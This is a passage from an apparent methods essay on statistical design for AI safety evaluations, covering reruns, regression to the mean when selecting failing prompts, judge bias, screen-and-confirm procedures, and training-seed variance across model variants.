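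Zhou and colleagues consider this the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark, where two or three runs were enough for a rough estimate. The running example needs many more because the noise is much larger than the differences between prompts. On 200 prompts, the estimated between-prompt variance would be only about 1.5 standard errors above zero with 10 paired runs each, and about 3 with 20. Even then, the evaluator would know that the effect varied but could not reliably tell which prompts responded. To choose those prompts, the evaluator would need new runs after the selection.

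### What reruns can't average away

With enough reruns, any real difference becomes statistically significant, however small. Wang gives the example of two models, one with a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and the other with a 61% chance. An evaluator therefore needs to decide separately how large an effect has to be to matter. Differences in the test setup become significant too. If each condition ran thousands of times on a different server, the differences that Kaplan found between servers would look like a well-established effect of training.

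Errors by the judge, the person or model that scores the answers, are partly random and partly consistent. Averaging repeated scores reduces the random part. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) score each answer repeatedly, with more repeats for answers whose scores vary most. But if a judge consistently misses 30% of misbehaviour, a fall in the misbehaviour rate from 50% to 10% will look like a fall from 35% to 7%, however many times the evaluator repeats the scoring.

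A worse problem arises when training changes the style of the answers and the judge reacts to style. Suppose the true misbehaviour rate stays at 50%, but the judge misses 10% of the misbehaviour before training and 20% afterwards, because the trained model words its harmful answers more politely. The measured rate then falls from 45% to 40%, a false improvement more than twice the size of the true average effect in the running example. More reruns would only make the evaluator more confident in it.

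Changing the conditions of a judgment can improve agreement more than repeating it. *GYROval* (2026) describes an earlier comparison that spent the same amount on a judge in two ways, repeating the judgment six times or repeating it three times while balancing the order of the options. Balancing the order raised agreement from 60.9% to 62.5% with GPT-4 as the judge and from 55.6% to 58.7% with ChatGPT. The gains are small and both judges are old, but one would expect gains if the judges tended to favour a particular position.

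Reruns also can't make up for a narrow set of prompts. If every prompt asks for harmful information in plain English, rerunning them can't show how the training changed the model's behaviour in other languages or in agentic tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways to divide a budget between questions, wordings and repeats on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Asking each question three times in one wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding questions first and then new wordings. The study estimated a score rather than the effect of an intervention, so the ratio may not carry over to paired comparisons.

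Training-run variation also remains, and only repeated training runs can measure it.

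## How can responsive prompts be selected without mistaking noise for an effect?

Suppose the developers in the running example run the original model once on each of the 200 prompts and save the roughly 100 on which it misbehaves. They then run the fine-tuned model on those prompts. Even if the training did nothing, the model will behave well on about 50 of them, because each prompt produces misbehaviour only half the time, and so misbehaviour will seem to have halved.

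The original model would have improved just as much on a second run. A prompt's result depends partly on its true misbehaviour rate and partly on luck. Picking the worst results favours prompts that had bad luck, which doesn't carry over to the next run. This is regression to the mean, and extra runs reduce it but don't remove it. If the developers run the original model ten times per prompt and keep the prompts with at least seven bad runs, about 34 prompts pass. Their misbehaviour rate is 74% in the runs used to select them and 50% in the next ones, so training that had no effect would appear to reduce misbehaviour by 24 points.

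The remedy is to rerun the original model alongside the new one and compare only the new runs.

### Retrying a treatment that failed

The captopril trial shows how large this error can be in medicine. Investigators randomly assigned 66 patients to captopril and 30 to go back on the three drugs that had already not worked for them. A patient counted as a responder if their diastolic pressure (the lower reading) fell below 90 mmHg or dropped by at least 10 mmHg.

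According to the FDA, 36 of the 66 patients on captopril (55%) had responded after eight weeks, as had 7 of the 30 on the old regimen (23%). At four weeks, 8 of the 30 on the old regimen had responded. The comparison therefore supports a gain of about 31 percentage points from captopril, not 55.

Some responses to the old regimen may have causes other than chance readings, such as patients taking their pills more reliably during a trial. Comparison with the group that went back to the old regimen corrects for these causes too, because they affect both groups. Rerunning the original model similarly corrects for any change in the server or scorer since the first runs, provided both models now run under the same conditions.

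Regression to the mean can also reduce statistical power. The FDA notes that patients may qualify for a trial because their symptoms are at a random high. When the symptoms subside, the drug has little left to improve.

### Selecting the original model's failures

Developers often build safety tests from earlier failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on safety testing published with the model, includes results on difficult conversations drawn from real use. OpenAI built this test around cases that its existing models handled badly, because recent models had come close to the top score on its older tests. Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier models' scores come from their latest versions, so they are probably from new runs rather than the runs used to select the conversations.

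Rerunning the selected prompts removes the effect of chance in the original runs, but selecting prompts on which one model failed still biases the comparison against that model. Suppose two models each misbehave every time on 20 of 200 prompts and never on the rest, with only two failing prompts in common. On the first model's 20 failures, the first model misbehaves 100% of the time and the second 10%. Reruns would confirm this difference, even though neither model is safer overall. Selecting the second model's failures would reverse the result.

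Astra's jailbreak results need the same care. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models that were instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected for this reason. Astra also did better than earlier models in a separate test, where the attackers adapt to whichever model they face. This is better evidence of a general improvement because the attacks don't depend on a list of old failures.

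Selecting prompts with a third model also avoids favouring either of the models being compared. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test of gender stereotypes with more than 600 prompts, chosen because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, gave biased answers to them. OpenAI used the test to compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1. None of these three models was used to select the prompts, so their chance bad answers could not affect which prompts were chosen.

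*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) retested failures without rerunning the original condition. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests for help with something impossible, such as carrying sand in an open funnel. The requests include prices and distances that encourage the model to calculate. The study took every case in which one of four models noticed the problem early but planned the task anyway, and retested it with three new prompts. One hinted that the task might be impossible, one stated that it was a trap, and one replaced the task with a plain question about the underlying fact.

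The hint turned 60% of these failures into correct refusals for Claude Opus 4.6, and 90% to 99% for the other three models. The other two prompts succeeded at least 90% of the time with every model. But Wu and colleagues don't report rerunning the same cases with the original wording, so some of the successes may be due to chance.

Chance probably explains little of the improvement for most of the models. GLM-5.1 refused correctly on 27% of the whole benchmark, so rerunning its failures without the hint would be unlikely to come near the 99% it reached with the hint. Claude Opus 4.6 refused correctly on 45% of the benchmark, so chance could explain much more of the 60% it reached with the hint. The retested cases may also be easier to recover than other failures, because the model had already noticed the problem.

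Wu and colleagues used a better check for the benchmark itself. They selected items that at least one of four strong models had failed, then repeated the test five times and kept an item only if most repeats gave the same kind of failure. This removes most items that a model rarely fails. But an item that a model fails half the time still has an even chance of being kept, so the final set will look somewhat easier on a further run. The four models were also among the 12 they later ranked, which puts those four at a slight disadvantage.

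A second experiment did not choose items based on the tested models' failures. Wu and colleagues ran two models that were not in the pool, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on all 1,145 items with and without a short instruction to check whether the task was possible. Correct refusals rose from 26% to 44–57% for GLM-5.1 and from 13% to 32–43% for DeepSeek, depending on the instruction.

These gains are smaller than the retest of failures would suggest. GLM-5.1 had noticed the problem and complied anyway on 44% of the items. If the hint fixed 99% of those, it would raise the overall rate by about 43 points, yet the instructions raised it by only 18 to 31. Differences in wording probably explain some of the gap. Another possible reason is that a retest of failures can find only gains. Wu and colleagues give the relation for paired answers:

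change in success rate = share of items rescued − share of items made worse

Retesting only the failures counts the items that an instruction rescues but misses those it makes worse. Even if the instruction has no effect, chance rescues some items and makes about as many others worse, so the two roughly cancel in a full comparison.

### Selecting prompts on which the models differ

The alternative is to run both models in the screen and keep the prompts on which the new one did better. This finds responsive prompts more directly, but chance now affects both models' results. Some prompts pass because the original model happened to do worse than usual, some because the new model happened to do better than usual, and many because of both.

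The table shows how each screen handles the 190 unresponsive prompts in the running example. Both models have a true misbehaviour rate of 50% on these prompts. Each screen runs every prompt ten times on each model it tests.

| Rule for keeping a prompt | Unresponsive prompts kept | Original model's apparent rate | New model's apparent rate | False improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model misbehaves at least 7 times | 33 | 74% | 50% | 24 points |
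| New model has at least 3 fewer bad runs | 25 | 68% | 32% | 37 points |

The first rule biases only the original model's screening runs. The selection didn't use any runs of the new model, so one fresh set of runs from each model gives a fair comparison. The second rule biases both models' screening runs. Rerunning either model alone would still leave a false improvement of 18 points, so the evaluator needs fresh runs of both.

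The first rule gains nothing in the running example, where all the prompts start at the same rate. It keeps only about two of the ten responsive prompts, and the same share of the others. But it works very well when the original model rarely misbehaves on the unresponsive prompts. If the misbehaviour rate on those prompts were 1% instead of 50%, running the original model three times on each prompt and keeping any with a bad run would keep about nine of the ten responsive prompts and six of the others. This selection takes 600 runs, and confirming the effect takes fewer than 100 more, whereas testing all the prompts without selection would take about 1,400.

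Both rules also drop prompts on which the training did harm. The first drops any prompt where the original model behaved well, and the second drops any where the new model did worse. An evaluator who has run both models can use the same screening data to make a second list, of prompts with at least three more bad runs after training than before. In the running example, this list would contain about 25 prompts, all unresponsive, and confirming it would take about 600 more runs. Testing both lists gives two chances of a false alarm, so each test should be stricter.

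A third rule keeps prompts with many bad runs across both models combined. If training has no effect, those runs are as likely to come from one model as the other, so the rule favours neither. It has the same weakness as the first rule when unresponsive prompts often produce misbehaviour.

### When the intervention decides what gets counted

Scoring can also introduce selection. Many evaluators drop refusals and unreadable answers, then calculate a rate from the rest. If training changes how often a model refuses, the rates before and after training describe different sets of questions.

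In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B in stages and tested it on KoBBQ, a Korean benchmark of social stereotypes. Some KoBBQ questions can't be settled from the information given, so the correct answer is "unknown". The table compares a model trained on writing style with the same model after further safety training, on 8,139 of these questions.

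| Answer | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (correct) | 6,519 | 7,416 |
| Stereotyped | 1,397 | 535 |
| Against the stereotype | 223 | 40 |
| Unreadable | 0 | 148 |
| Stereotyped share of the two kinds of wrong answer | 86% | 93% |

Safety training cut stereotyped answers by 62%, but their share of the readable wrong answers rose because training removed a larger proportion of the wrong answers that went against the stereotype. The rise in share doesn't mean that training made the model more prejudiced. Of the 535 stereotyped answers that remained, 517 were on questions where the model had also given the stereotyped answer before training.

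The rise disappears when the same questions are counted before and after the training. Both models gave a readable wrong answer to 564 questions, and the stereotyped share of those answers was 93.4% before the training and 92.9% after. This doesn't establish what the model would have preferred on the other questions, because the two models' answers determined which questions were among the 564. Han notes more generally that the share of stereotyped answers can't measure a change in preference when the training affects which questions the model answers.

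Cartagena and Teixeira's comparison of conversations with at least one tool call has a similar weakness, because the system prompt affected which conversations included one. The safe course is to choose one list of prompts before the confirmation runs, keep every prompt on it for both models, and count a refusal as an outcome. Unreadable answers also need a rule. When Han checked the 148 by hand or by recovering their text, 42 had chosen an option, and 34 of those were stereotyped. Adding them brings the total to 569, still far below 1,397.

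### The procedure

Together, these precautions give a procedure with five steps.

1. Fix the rules. Decide how many times to run each prompt, what difference a prompt must show to pass, how to score refusals and unreadable answers, and which test to use at the end.
2. Screen. Run both models on every prompt, with the same server, settings and scorer.
3. Select. Apply the rule to produce one list of prompts.
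4. Set the screening runs aside. They have done their job and play no part in the estimate.
5. Confirm. Run both models again on every prompt on the list, and estimate the effect from these runs alone.

The evaluator can adjust the passing mark after seeing the screening results without biasing the estimate, because the confirmation runs are independent of the screening results. Dropping a prompt after seeing its confirmation runs would bias the estimate. Fixing the passing mark in advance still helps, because other people can then apply the same rule to another model. The FDA asks investigators to describe the selection in full in the protocol and the final report. For a language model, that would include how many prompts entered the screen and how many passed.

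An evaluator who already has many runs of both models can split them, using some to select prompts and the rest to estimate the effect. An evaluator still planning a study can save money by collecting the second set of runs only for the selected prompts.

Cross-fitting is a variant that wastes less data. The evaluator splits the runs in two, selects prompts using the first half and estimates the effect using the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. The two selections usually differ somewhat, so the average doesn't describe a single list of prompts. To make results less sensitive to cases dominated by noise, OpenAI used a method called cross-fit filtering when it tested whether a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from GPT-5.4's written reasoning.

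### The running example

In the screening stage, the evaluator runs the original model and the new model ten times each on each of the 200 prompts, for a total of 4,000 runs. A prompt passes if the new model has at least three fewer bad runs than the original.

On a responsive prompt, the two models average five bad runs and one bad run, and the prompt passes the screen 79% of the time. On an unresponsive prompt, both models average five, and chance produces a difference of three or more in the right direction 13% of the time. The screen therefore keeps about 8 of the 10 responsive prompts and about 25 of the 190 unresponsive ones.

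The true average effect on these 33 prompts is 8 × 40 / 33, or 9.7 points. The variance of a paired run, averaged over the list, is about 0.46. The sample-size formula then gives

n = 7.85 × 0.46 / 0.097² ≈ 385 paired runs

This is about 12 runs of each model on each prompt, or roughly 800 runs. The whole study takes about 4,800 runs. Without selection, achieving the same power would take about 19,300 runs on these 200 prompts, or 19,600 with a new prompt for every paired run. Selection therefore cuts the number of runs by about three-quarters, and most of the remaining runs are used for screening.

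The power of the confirmation stage also depends on how many responsive prompts pass the screen, which varies by chance. Power falls to about 59% if only six pass and rises to about 93% if all ten pass. The average over all outcomes is close to the planned 80%.

**Reusing the screening runs would inflate the estimated effect.** In those runs, the 25 unresponsive prompts improve by an average of 37 points through chance alone, and the 8 responsive prompts improve by 47 points instead of their true 40. The average across all 33 prompts is 39 points, four times the true average of 9.7. Combining the screening and confirmation runs would still give about 23 points.

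The error is just as large when the training does nothing. About 26 of the 200 prompts would pass, with an average apparent improvement of 37 points. In an ordinary test on those runs, that average would be more than eight standard errors from zero. In fresh runs of both models, it would be about zero.

The evaluator could also screen with fewer runs or a stricter passing mark. The table gives average results, with enough confirmation runs to reach 80% power if the screen performs as expected.

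| Screening runs per model | Fewer bad runs needed to pass | Responsive kept (of 10) | Others kept (of 190) | Confirmation runs per model on each prompt | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 6.6 | 33 | 21 | 3,700 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.6 | 10 | 24 | 2,700 |
| 10 | 3 | 7.9 | 25 | 12 | 4,800 |
| 10 | 4 | 6.1 | 11 | 10 | 4,300 |
| 20 | 6 | 8.3 | 8 | 5 | 8,200 |

The screen in the table that takes the least compute loses almost two-thirds of the responsive prompts. It also makes the study less reliable than the calculation implies, because sometimes only one or two responsive prompts pass. Allowing for this, the study's power is about 70%. A screen with ten runs takes more compute but keeps most of the responsive prompts. With 20 runs, about half of the kept prompts are responsive, but the extra screening takes far more compute than it saves in confirmation.

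A significant result in the confirmation stage shows that the training reduced misbehaviour on the list as a whole, but not which eight prompts responded. With 12 runs of each model, the difference on an unresponsive prompt has a standard error of 20 percentage points, so several unresponsive prompts will still seem to improve a lot. An evaluator who uses the confirmation runs to pick out individual prompts needs another set of fresh runs to test that new selection.

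### Fresh runs or fresh prompts

Fresh runs are enough when the claim concerns only the prompts on the list, because the new answers don't depend on the luck that helped some prompts get selected.

Testing a claim about a kind of prompt requires new prompts of that kind. Suppose the evaluator reads the 33 prompts and notices that many of them ask about doses of medicine. Rerunning those prompts can't show whether training improves answers about doses in general, so the evaluator has to write new questions about doses and run both models on them. If 60% of such questions are responsive, the average effect is 24 points. About 17 new questions with five paired runs each, or 170 runs across both models, would give 80% power after allowing for differences between prompts as well as between answers. With so few questions, it would be prudent to add somewhat more.

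This works only if the responsive prompts have something in common that the evaluator can recognise in advance. If the ten responsive prompts are scattered at random, 17 new prompts will include only about one responsive prompt, so a null result will not be evidence against the original list.

Clinical investigators always face the second situation, because they can't reset a patient. The FDA describes a design, from work by Simon and colleagues, that divides a trial's patients into two parts. Investigators search the first part for a genetic marker that predicts response. They then test the drug in the second part, both in all patients and in those with the marker, while limiting the combined risk of a false positive across the two tests. The FDA suggests that a separate team might do the search, so that the people running the trial don't learn who received the drug. Kaplan similarly wrote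 new questions for the two dimensions of behaviour that had seemed to change most, and one of the two apparent effects mostly disappeared.

New prompts are also necessary when the developers trained on the old ones, because rerunning a training example many times would only measure more precisely how well the model had learned it. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI tested resistance to prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads) with examples from the same data it had used for training, and warned that the results don't show how the model handles new attacks. For Astra, OpenAI generated half of each fixed jailbreak test with an attacker that had supplied no training data.

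At temperature zero, rerunning a prompt adds little evidence because the model usually repeats its answer, even if that answer depended on the layout of the prompt. Han gave the safety-trained model 1,402 KoBBQ questions at temperature zero, with the answer options in each of three positions. On 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between answering and abstaining when only the position changed. A screen could easily select such questions, and identical reruns would usually confirm them. Changing the order of the options or the wording in the confirmation stage would expose them.

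Scoring errors can also persist in fresh runs. If a scorer misreads the new model's style on certain prompts, the screen will tend to keep those prompts, and the same scorer will repeat the mistake in the fresh runs. Han used two automatic detectors to check whether financial advice included required warnings. When the looser detector found a warning, the stricter one agreed 99% of the time for one version of the model but only 44% for another. An evaluator can guard against this by having a second scorer, or a person, check a sample of the confirmation answers without knowing which model wrote them.

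New prompts must also differ in substance from the old ones. The 8,139 questions in Han's comparison come from only 264 templates, and SaliTrap contains up to five versions of each scenario. If an evaluator splits such a set at random, versions of the same question will land in both halves, and an apparent effect that comes from a quirk of wording can pass the screen in one half and the confirmation in the other. Splitting by template or scenario keeps all versions of a question in the same half.

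## What if the units are model variants instead of prompts?

A developer who maintains several versions of a model may want to know which of them a safety recipe improves. The units are then model variants, and each takes far more compute to study than a prompt does. A single fine-tuned model can answer all 200 prompts in the running example, but measuring the recipe's effect on 50 variants requires at least 50 training runs, plus as many again for a proper control. An independent second measurement requires new training runs too. The study thus resembles a clinical trial, where measuring each patient's response requires a course of treatment, and screening a unit can take as much work as confirming it.

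Unlike trial investigators, though, the developer can give the treatment to one copy of a unit and the control to another.

### A control that also receives training

Comparing a variant before and after safety training mixes the effect of the safety content with the effect that any further training would have. Further training alone can have a large effect. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made small models comply with harmful requests more often. If further training alone raises misbehaviour by 6 points and the safety content lowers it by 10, the comparison shows a fall of only 4 points. A developer choosing between the old model and the new one needs that figure, but it understates the effect of the safety content.

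To measure the effect of the safety content, the developer needs a copy of the same checkpoint trained for the same length of time, with the same settings, on data without that content. The choice of control data also matters. Fraser and colleagues found that a model lost much less safety when trained on its own answers to the questions in their harmless datasets than when trained on the original answers. Good control data therefore resembles the safety data in format, in how unfamiliar the text is to the model, and in everything else except the safety content.

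Matching the length of training can create a new difference between variants. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), copies of one partly trained model received 500 million tokens of either web text or safety text, followed by identical later training. The safety collection contained only 219 million tokens, so the researchers repeated it to reach 500 million. To check whether the repetition mattered, they trained another copy on a single pass through the collection and ran the later training with three seeds. The single-pass results closely matched those from the full 500 million tokens on one test of harmful requests and were in the same direction on another, so repetition probably explains little of the effect.

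### What reruns remove and what only training removes

Suppose a study has V variants. For each variant, the developer trains T pairs of models, one with the safety content and one without, and collects R paired runs from each pair. The variance of the average effect is

[σ_v² + (σ_t² + σ_w²/R) / T] / V

Here σ_v² is the variance of the true effect across variants, σ_t² is the variance that training-run variation adds to the difference within a pair, and σ_w² is the noise in one paired run. More reruns shrink only the σ_w² term. More training runs per variant also shrink the σ_t² term, and only more variants shrink the σ_v² term.

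If a model misbehaves half the time, 100 answers estimate its misbehaviour rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 2,000 answers reduce that to about 1 point. But if retraining with a new seed typically moves the rate by 10 points, the extra answers only add precision about one model, whose rate may be unusually high or low. Abouzahra makes the same point about test scenarios, since adding more of them cannot show how much training runs vary.

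Researchers can separate the two kinds of noise by repeating one step at a time. *SHARD* (2026) reports a test that held a trained safety component fixed and sampled five answers to each of 50 prompts, because retraining every model was too expensive. The results varied by a few points, but this variation does not measure how much a newly trained component would differ. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which is not a safety study, instead repeats the same training recipe with new seeds while keeping the test and the decoding fixed. The spread shows how much results differ when the recipe stays the same. In that study, training variance was about twice the sampling variance.

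*No Safe Dose* (2026) varies both the training seed and the generation seed for an image generator. The researchers trained five models on data with no unsafe images and gave each model five generation seeds. The training seed accounted for 55% of the variance in the rate of unsafe output, but only 6% in a second group of five models, whose data included some unsafe images. The paper gives a 95% interval of 16.7% to 18.8% for the first group's rate. That width matches a calculation that treats all 25 measurements as independent, although they come from only five models. Allowing for the correlation between measurements from the same model widens the interval to roughly 15% to 20%, which is still below the second group's rate.

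Lanyon and colleagues show that repeating only the unlearning step can be misleading. Some unlearning methods are deterministic, so repeated runs on the same model give identical results and make the method look perfectly reliable. For one such method, accuracy on the material to be forgotten had a standard deviation of about 21 points across image classifiers that differed only in their original training seed. This is the variation between variants in the formula above. They also note that repeating the original fine-tuning is practical for some language models. Preparing a new copy of a 1-billion-parameter model for an unlearning test took them about ten minutes.

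### How large training-run variation is

Published measurements of the spread between seeds range from negligible to larger than the effect under study. *DACE* (2026) compares two methods of safety training on a 7-billion-parameter model, with three seeds for each. The main differences in safety were 10 to 100 times larger than the spread between seeds, but the methods differed in compliance with harmless requests by no more than the seeds did.

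Several studies also show that the variation between seeds depends on what the researchers measure. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two seeds of the same recipe differed by at most 2.3 points in their rate of unsafe answers but by up to 8 points in how often they refused harmless requests. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds a component to an existing unlearning method. The component improved the main score by 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.003 over three seeds. Resistance to an attacker who tries to restore the material by further training also improved, by 0.101 on a different scale, but with a standard deviation of 0.032. A developer who checked the seeds only on the main score would have greatly underestimated the variation in the other result.

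Small absolute differences can also be large relative to a score near zero. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports that one model had a mean score of 0.027 on the forgotten material, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across seeds. That is almost a fifth of the mean, although the paper describes its variation across seeds as small relative to the means.

In *Why2Speak* (2026), even the direction of the effect depended on the seed. The paper trained a model three times to maximise accuracy, then measured how much its behaviour depended on its reasoning. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each significantly different from zero by the test applied to that run. Someone who tested only one of these models could have reported a significant effect whose direction another run contradicted.

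Variation between training runs may also grow during training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated unlearning with four seeds, and the results started close together but steadily spread out after the first few steps. A shortened pilot would therefore probably underestimate the variation in the full procedure.

Most of these estimates rest on two to four seeds, which is too few to measure a standard deviation well. With three runs and normally distributed results, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. So a small observed spread is weak evidence that one training run is enough, unless the effect is as large relative to the spread as the safety differences in *DACE*.

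### A measured analogue with 27 lineages

No safety study on this scale measures how an intervention's effect varies across model variants, but a study of agent software gives an idea of the numbers involved. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) asked models to write a harness, the program through which a model perceives and acts, for ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. Each model then revised its program twice using results from five games, and the researchers tested every version on 20 other games. They did this three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, which gave 27 independent lineages of programs. The revisions are the intervention, and each new measurement of their effect requires a new lineage.

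The average score rose by 2.8 points out of 100, with an interval from −1.4 to 7.4. The changes in individual lineages had a standard deviation of 11.9 points, so Lehmann and Vahdati estimate that a study of 27 lineages could detect an average change of 6.4 to 6.7 points with 80% power. The study could easily have missed a useful gain of 3 or 4 points. Detecting a 3-point gain would take about 126 lineages, at an average of $671 each.

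More evaluations of the same programs would probably have helped little. Ten evaluations of one finished program had a standard deviation of 4.0 points. If that was typical, evaluation noise contributed about a fifth of the variance in the changes, and unlimited evaluations would still leave a detectable change of about 5.9 points. This estimate rests on a single program that the researchers chose after seeing the results. If the typical standard deviation was 8 points, unlimited evaluations would lower the detectable change to about 2.1 points.

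The three lineages from GPT-5.6 Sol at its "high" effort setting clearly show the difference between the two kinds of noise. The same procedure changed their scores by +33, −15 and −11 points. Lehmann and Vahdati evaluated two of these lineages again, three times before revision and three times after, and found an average gain of 31 points in one and a loss of 17 in the other. The reruns confirmed that one program had improved and the other had got worse, but they couldn't show which outcome to expect from a fourth lineage.

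### An example with model variants

Suppose a safety recipe lowers misbehaviour by 30 points in a quarter of variants and does nothing in the rest. Training-run variation has a standard deviation of 10 points in each condition, and the developer collects enough answers from each model to make evaluation noise negligible. The variance of the difference within a pair is then 10² + 10² = 200, and the variance between variants is 0.25 × 0.75 × 30² ≈ 169. The average effect is 7.5 points, so without selection the study needs

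n = 7.85 × (169 + 200) / 7.5² ≈ 52 variants

With one safety run and one control run for each, that makes 104 training runs.

With selection, the developer first trains one pair of models for each of 25 variants and keeps the variants in which the safety copy misbehaves at least 15 points less often than the control. This threshold is halfway between no effect and the full effect, so it keeps 86% of responsive variants and 14% of the others, or about eight variants. About five of these are responsive, and the average effect among the eight is about 20 points. Confirming that effect takes eight new pairs by the same formula. The total is 50 + 16 = 66 training runs, about a third fewer than without selection. Three-quarters of these runs are used only for screening, not for the estimate.

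**Confirming the result requires retraining the variants.** In the screening results, the eight variants seem to improve by about 30 points on average instead of 20, because some of the differences came from lucky training runs. Fresh answers remove this kind of error when the units are prompts, but here the luck is in the trained parameters, so fresh answers from the same models would reproduce the 30 points almost exactly.

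Eight pairs are also too few. The formula assumes that the developer knows the variance, but in a real study the developer must estimate it from the same eight differences, and a t-test on them has only about 67% power. Lehmann and Vahdati make the same correction and need 14 lineages instead of 12 to detect a 10-point gain. Here the correction raises the confirmation stage from eight variants to ten, and finding ten that pass requires screening about 31. The total becomes 82 training runs, instead of 108 without selection. The number that pass varies by chance, but the developer can keep screening until ten pass, and this does not bias the estimate.

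The saving depends heavily on training-run variation. The table includes the small-sample correction and keeps the threshold at 15 points.

| Standard deviation between training runs | Training runs without selection | Variants screened | Variants retrained | Training runs with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 60 | 12 | 3 | 30 |
| 10 points | 108 | 31 | 10 | 82 |
| 20 points | 276 | 121 | 48 | 338 |

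Selection halves the work at 4 points, which is roughly what the most extreme case in Fraser and colleagues' study implies. At 20 points, selection takes more work than testing every variant, because the screen produces too many errors to justify training every candidate.

### Selecting by a known trait

A developer can avoid most of this extra training by choosing variants based on a known trait, such as their size or earlier training. The trait doesn't need to predict very accurately which variants will respond. In the example with a 10-point standard deviation, if the trait picks out 70% of responsive variants and 30% of the others, confirming the effect takes about 22 variants and 44 training runs. That is roughly half as many runs as with the more accurate screen that requires training, but the developer needs about 55 variants to choose from.

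Evidence on model size is mixed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that larger models were more prone to emergent misalignment, although only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across seeds. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size among eight models. This is weak evidence against a link, because a correlation below about 0.7 would not be statistically significant with eight models, and the study used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset. Both studies measured susceptibility to emergent misalignment, so size might help to find variants with more misbehaviour to reduce, but neither study shows that size predicts which of those variants safety training will fix.

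Earlier training may be more informative. *Similar Models Learn Differently* found that the text a model saw at the end of pretraining affected how much a later stage of training eroded its refusals. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) attributed roughly half of the variation in refusal rates among 150 small models to the choice of pretraining data, a third to differences between base models trained on the same data, and a fifth to the seed used in later training. These shares are imprecise, but they suggest that a developer could learn a good deal from a variant's history, and more by running the variant before any safety training.

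A screening run that uses a shortened version of the safety training would miss an effect that appears only late in training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that emergent misalignment appeared late in fine-tuning, when the model had nearly finished learning the main task. A safety effect might develop equally late.

### Removing an adapter or a steering vector

Switching off an adapter is the counterpart of randomised withdrawal. The adapter adds a correction ΔW to a frozen set of parameters W, so the model uses

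W + g × ΔW

The adapter is on when g = 1 and off when g = 0. *CLEAR* (2026) sets g according to how risky a prompt appears, so an evaluator could also test intermediate strengths. A steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations, allows the same comparison.

Switching the adapter on and off shows whether the safe behaviour depends on it, and the evaluator can easily repeat the test on any number of prompts. But every repetition uses the same adapter, so even a hundred of them amount to one sample from the training recipe and can't show how much results vary between training runs. Switching the adapter off also leaves a control without the extra training, so any difference could come from the training itself rather than its safety content. To isolate the effect of the safety content, the evaluator should replace the adapter with one trained for equally long on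 other data.

Withdrawal is most informative when the model has changed since developers built the component. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares steering with ordinary safety training, using the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe answers for both. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 harmless examples and applied the old steering vectors without recalculating them. Turning a vector off in the updated model shows whether it still works there, which a comparison with the original model can't show.

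A switch can also identify prompts that cannot respond. In *SafeRI* (2026), which studies models that read images and text, a detector turns the adapter on only when an answer seems about to become unsafe. While the adapter is off, the model chooses each word exactly as the original would. If the detector would not activate during any possible answer to a prompt, the adapter has no effect on that prompt. An evaluator could therefore screen out prompts where the detector never activates, though a rare activation might not appear in a small number of runs.

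## When does another method find a concentrated effect more cheaply?

Screening and confirming takes about 4,800 runs in the running example, compared with 19,600 for a test of the average on new prompts. But some tests can detect a strong effect on a few units without selecting them first, and some trial designs identify the responding units during the study. Which method needs the fewest runs depends mainly on how many prompts respond.

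### Rank tests for rare, large responses

In 1979 Good proposed a test for treatments that affect only some subjects, and in 1988 Conover and Salsburg worked out which test is most powerful when few subjects respond. In their model, most treated subjects do no better than controls, while a responder does as well as the best of a fixed number of controls drawn at random. If that number is two, the most powerful test is the ordinary Wilcoxon rank sum, which ranks everyone's outcome and adds up the treated group's ranks. If the number is larger, the most powerful test gives far more weight to the top ranks. *Inference with interference between units in an fMRI experiment of motor inhibition* (2011) points out that these weights have no obvious interpretation but almost match a simpler set that Stephenson published in 1981.

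Stephenson's test counts how many of all possible groups of m units have a treated unit with the largest outcome. Rosenbaum's (2007) *Confidence Intervals for Uncommon but Dramatic Responses to Treatment* applies the idea to matched pairs, which suits prompts. For each group of m prompts, the evaluator finds the prompt whose misbehaviour rate changed most and checks whether the rate fell. If training has no effect, it will have fallen in about half the groups.

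Suppose misbehaviour rises by 10 points on each of four prompts and falls by 35 on a fifth, for an average rise of 1 point. With m = 3, the fifth prompt is in 6 of the 10 possible groups and has the largest change in each. Five prompts are too few for a significant result, but on a larger set such a test can detect a benefit to some units even when the average effect is negative, as *Beyond the Sharp Null* (2017) notes.

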